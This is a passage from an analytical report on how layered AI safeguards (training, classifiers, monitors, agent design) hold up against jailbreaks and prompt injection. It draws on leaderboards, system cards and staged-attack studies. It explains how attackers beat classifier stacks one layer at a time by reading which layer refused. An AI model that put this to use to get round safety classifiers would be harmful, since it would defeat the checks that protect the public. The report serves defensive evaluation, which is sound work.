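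0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and two of the three layers add nothing.

Even a small weakness shared by all the layers can greatly increase the share of attacks that get through. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of attacks overall, that 1% of attacks use a cipher none of them can decode, and that the layers fail independently on everything else. About 1.07% of attacks then get past all three, over ten times the figure for fully independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower this only to 1.01%, whereas adding one that could decode the cipher and missed a random 10% of attacks would lower it to 0.11%.

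OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how large the overlap can be. The card covers a family of models released in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship. OpenAI tested an automated monitor that checks both the user's prompts and the model's answers on difficult cases of high-risk biology and cybersecurity. The table converts the detection rates into miss rates and adds what the checks would have missed if they were independent.

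| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed in both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

This assumes OpenAI's overall detection rate counts a case as caught if either check flags it, which would explain why that rate is higher than both separate rates. In both subjects, the two checks together missed about four times as many cases as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer caught less than one extra case in 100.

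Some overlap is expected because both checks use the same monitor. Layers with different designs should overlap less, and Anthropic's probe and classifier seemed to miss different attacks. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, and keeps this training separate from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. The figures above don't test whether that works, since they cover only the monitor.

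### Attacking one layer at a time

Three independent layers also give less protection if the attacker can tell which one refused. An attacker who can't tell has to get past all three at once, which takes 1,000 tries on average at a 0.1% chance of success per try. If each refusal reveals which layer caused it, the attacker can work on one layer at a time and keep what already works. Each layer then takes ten tries on average, so all three take about 30.

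McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STACK* on a system they built from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with one classifier on its prompts and another on its answers. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. A standard attack failed on all of a set of especially dangerous requests, even with 40 attempts at each. It succeeded on more than 71% when the same model had no classifiers.

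A staged attack, which dealt with the layers separately, succeeded on 71% of requests with both classifiers running. It took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor to develop. A version developed on a stand-in system took 15 hours and succeeded on 33%, although the researchers chose what to carry over by testing it on the target's separate components. The simple calculation probably exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because the parts of an attack can interfere with one another. On the model without classifiers, the staged attack did worse than the standard one.

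McKenzie and colleagues recommend four changes to systems of this kind:

- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write them.
- Run every layer on every request, even after one has flagged it, so that response times don't reveal which layer objected.
- Keep the safeguard models private, and don't release close relatives of them or offer them as a public moderation service.
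- Train the classifiers on private data, so that a stand-in built from public models resembles them less.

Some of this conflicts with what users and developers want. Claude Fable 5 tells users when a classifier has blocked a request, which helps a programmer whose harmless question was blocked but also lets an attacker see which layer to work on. Running every layer on every request would lose most of the savings from Anthropic's two-stage design.

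The number of tries an attacker needs also affects how much monitoring can contribute. If each failed try had a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, an attacker who needed 30 tries would have a 26% chance of losing the account, and one who needed 1,000 would almost certainly lose it. Attackers can open new accounts, but doing so repeatedly takes time and may attract attention. Monitoring therefore contributes more when attackers can't tell which layer blocked them, because they then need more tries.

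### Four commercial systems under the same attacks

Small research systems can show how layers fail, but commercial systems have more and larger classifiers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports the technical results behind FAR.AI's ranking. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and adapted them so that developers would not already have blocked the exact wording. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

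They screened every combination on a few requests and tested the promising ones on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
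|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that attacking Grok 4.5 cost $24 in the cyber domain alone. All the paper's prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

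The difference between the two pairs of models is much too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, compared with 63 in 1,000 for Grok 4.5. The counts alone therefore support only about a 20-fold difference. The larger gap in dollars must also depend on other parts of the estimate, such as the price of running each attack.

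The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones when Timm and colleagues compared them with human labels on 600 answers. In biology they missed 33%, so the counts of universal biology jailbreaks are probably too low. If the graders missed a third of the harmful answers from a jailbreak that always worked, it would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. They can't have missed that many for every attack, because the expert-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

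Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the evidence is observational. The four models come from different companies and differ in their training as well as their filters, and outside testers can't switch off a hosted model's classifiers to measure their effect. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is a little more informative. Biology jailbreaks fell from ten to none, while the other four domains had about as many as before or more. A new safeguard aimed at biology could explain this pattern, but so could a change in how the developer trained the model to refuse.

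### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the team had found one in every system it tested, but that the time required was rising for some models and kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours for models six months apart.

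More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability scores and resistance to jailbreaks, so capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance. He credits deliberate engineering, including separate classifiers, for the improvement in resistance.

His best evidence for this comes from a single model, where finding a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harms. Because the weights were the same in both cases, general intelligence can't explain the difference. Extra protection for biology probably explains it, but that could include refusal training as well as classifiers. The comparison also isolates the effect of classifiers less well than switching one off would, because some kinds of harmful request may be harder to disguise than others.

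### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two teams ran very different tests, and OpenAI reports in its own system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Week of 13 July 2026, after the card's publication | Several rounds before the card's publication on 9 July |
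| What the attacker could see | The model's answers | Also the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' labels in real time |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | New attacks in each round, with repairs by OpenAI in response |
| Tasks | Chat requests in five domains, some with scripted follow-ups | Cybersecurity, including long tasks with tools |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round, often within hours |

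These results are compatible. FAR.AI's test left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, because they were too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests. The test is good evidence that someone who recombines public techniques is unlikely to break GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's is good evidence that skilled people with inside information can. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, so FAR.AI probably faced a somewhat stronger system. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

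This is unlikely to be chance, because the same thing happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that model either, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in conversations where the model acted as an agent.

Nobody has measured which of these differences in the tests matters most. AISI's experts would have seen from the classifiers' labels which layer had stopped an attack and when a change had helped. A real attacker without them would probably need longer than a few hours, though how much longer is unknown. AISI could find out by having comparable teams attack the same version of the model, some with the extra information and some with only the ordinary product.

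### Prompt injection across models

Models rank differently on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, a news site, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against the first model and 17% against the second.

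Google therefore has the best result here, although its older Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's test. The models differ, and the two tests also depend on different defences, since a classifier that looks for weapons chemistry does not block an instruction to forward an email.

The tracker found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because a closed model may come with its provider's filters, while a company hosting an open-weight model has to add its own.

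These figures also depend on the limit of 15 attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

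### Switching a layer off

A developer can measure what a layer contributes by running the same attack on the same model with the layer on and off. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents that use tools.

With real-time blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% under the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, the jailbroken model solved none.

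The blocking system stopped 88% of what the jailbreak would otherwise have achieved, which is strong evidence that this layer matters. The model apparently did the tasks when nothing blocked it, so the experiment doesn't measure the model's own refusals. The fall from 10.0% to 0% is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew the attack it was fixing, and AISI's experts kept finding others.

Testing a model with the outer layers off also shows how many attacks those layers have to stop. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* takes its headline figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. Training alone left the browser agent open to nearly a third of the attacks in that test. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, so the figure can't be used to rank them. Anthropic's tests include a Gray Swan benchmark and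 a set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI's use known attacks on connected services, such as a user's mailbox.

OpenAI also scores successive models on prompt injections through web searches and tool calls. The score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better training is a likely cause, but the whole model changed between the two, so the comparison is observational.

### The evidence for each layer

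The table lists the most useful comparisons, including some from earlier experiments. A comparison is controlled if only the layer changes, and observational if other things change too. It is self-reported if the people who built the defence also tested it.

| Layer | Source | What changed | Without it, or before | With it, or after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Maini and colleagues | Safety text and warning tags in the training data | 38.8% of harmful requests answered after later mathematics training | About 8% | Controlled, self-reported |
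| Post-training | Guo and colleagues | Training GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions | 36.2% of tasks broken | 11.7% | Controlled, self-reported |
| Post-training | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol | Injection score of 0.423 | 0.910 | Observational, self-reported |
| Classifier | McKenzie and colleagues | Two classifiers around Qwen3-14B | Over 71% success | 0% for a standard attack, 71% for a staged one | Controlled, self-reported |
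| Classifier | OpenAI | Blocking on GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% of tasks solved | 10.0% | Controlled, self-reported |
| Agent design | Garby and colleagues | CaMeL's policy checks | 5 of 622 attacks succeeded | 0 of 588 | Controlled |
| Monitoring and repair | OpenAI | Repairs after finding a jailbreak | 10.0% of tasks solved | 0% | Observational, self-reported |
| Several at once | Davies | Newer model and safeguards | 10 minutes to a universal jailbreak | 7 hours | Observational |

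The evidence for a large effect on jailbreaks is strongest for classifiers. In Anthropic's own static test, they cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which is consistent with OpenAI's result. But the effect depends heavily on the attacker, as the staged attack on Qwen3-14B showed and as Nasr and colleagues found with small injection detectors. McKenzie and colleagues tested their own system, but they had little reason to exaggerate its strength because they were trying to break it.

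The evidence on pretraining is controlled but comes from small models. It also concerns a different danger because, like the filtering experiments, it measures what survives later training. It doesn't show how much pretraining adds to the robustness of a hosted model behind good classifiers.

The row for agent design understates that layer's contribution because it shows only what CaMeL's policy checks added and leaves out the effect of separating the planner from the reader. The policy checks also greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

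The evidence is weakest for monitoring after release. OpenAI's repair came before the launch and concerned one attack. A proper test would compare similar products with and without monitoring over several months, and count how many attackers succeeded and for how long. Companies have good reason not to leave a product unmonitored for an experiment, so this evidence may have to come from simulated attackers.

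### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

It is tempting to turn such a table into shares, with so much of a system's robustness due to training and so much to classifiers. A made-up example shows why this fails. Suppose that an attack succeeds at these rates:

| | No classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 80% | 10% |
| Safety training | 40% | 5% |

Training and the classifier together lower the attack success rate by 75 percentage points. Training alone lowers it by 40 points and the classifier alone by 70, which add up to 110 points, or 147% of the combined effect. When each is added after the other, training lowers the rate by a further 5 points and the classifier by a further 35, which add up to 40 points, or 53% of the combined effect. Each layer stops many attacks that the other would also stop, so the share credited to each depends on which is added first.

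Averaging each layer's contribution over every possible order of adding the layers gives shares that add up to the total. This average is called the Shapley value. In this example, training gets (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5 points and the classifier gets (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5, which together make 75. But this is only a convention for dividing the credit. A developer who already has a classifier would gain 5 points by adding training, not 22.5.

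Developers also adjust layers to one another, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. On OpenAI's test of biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol by itself gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe requests, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. It also refused 1.1% of harmless requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. A developer with a strong monitor can let the model refuse less. Someone who measured only the model would conclude that it had become less safe, even if the whole system had become safer.

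The layers also protect against different threats, so no single percentage can describe how much each contributes. Limits on an agent's tools don't stop a chat user from getting dangerous instructions, and a hosted classifier doesn't protect an open-weight model.

### The missing experiment

A factorial experiment would measure the layers together by testing every combination. Five layers, each on or off, give 32 combinations. Every version would start from the same architecture and the same amount of computing. A new team would attack each version, with the same time, money and information as the other teams, and would adapt its attacks to that version. The researchers would record how long each team took to succeed, how many harmless requests each version refused and how many ordinary tasks it completed.

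Such an experiment could use 16 well-chosen combinations, half of the 32 possible. That is enough to estimate the average result, the effects of the five layers and the ten interactions between pairs of layers, provided that interactions among three or more layers are negligible. They may not be, because a cipher that three layers all fail to decode would create such an interaction, so testing all 32 combinations would be safer.

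Pretraining is expensive, but it needs only two runs, one with the safety measures and one without. Applying two versions of post-training to each pretrained model gives four models. A developer can then switch classifiers, agent design features and monitoring on and off without retraining. People would also be a large expense. Each combination would need several teams of attackers, because one exceptionally good attacker could decide its result, and monitoring would need weeks of attacks and repairs to have any effect.

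Developers could begin by testing the eight deployment combinations on a model they already have. An even smaller start would be to finish the experiment on GPT-5 Mini. Guo and colleagues reported results for the original model, the trained model and the trained model with a monitor (7.1%), but not for the original model with a monitor. If that combination were also near 7%, the training would have added little to a monitored system, but if it stayed near 30%, most of the protection would have come from the training.
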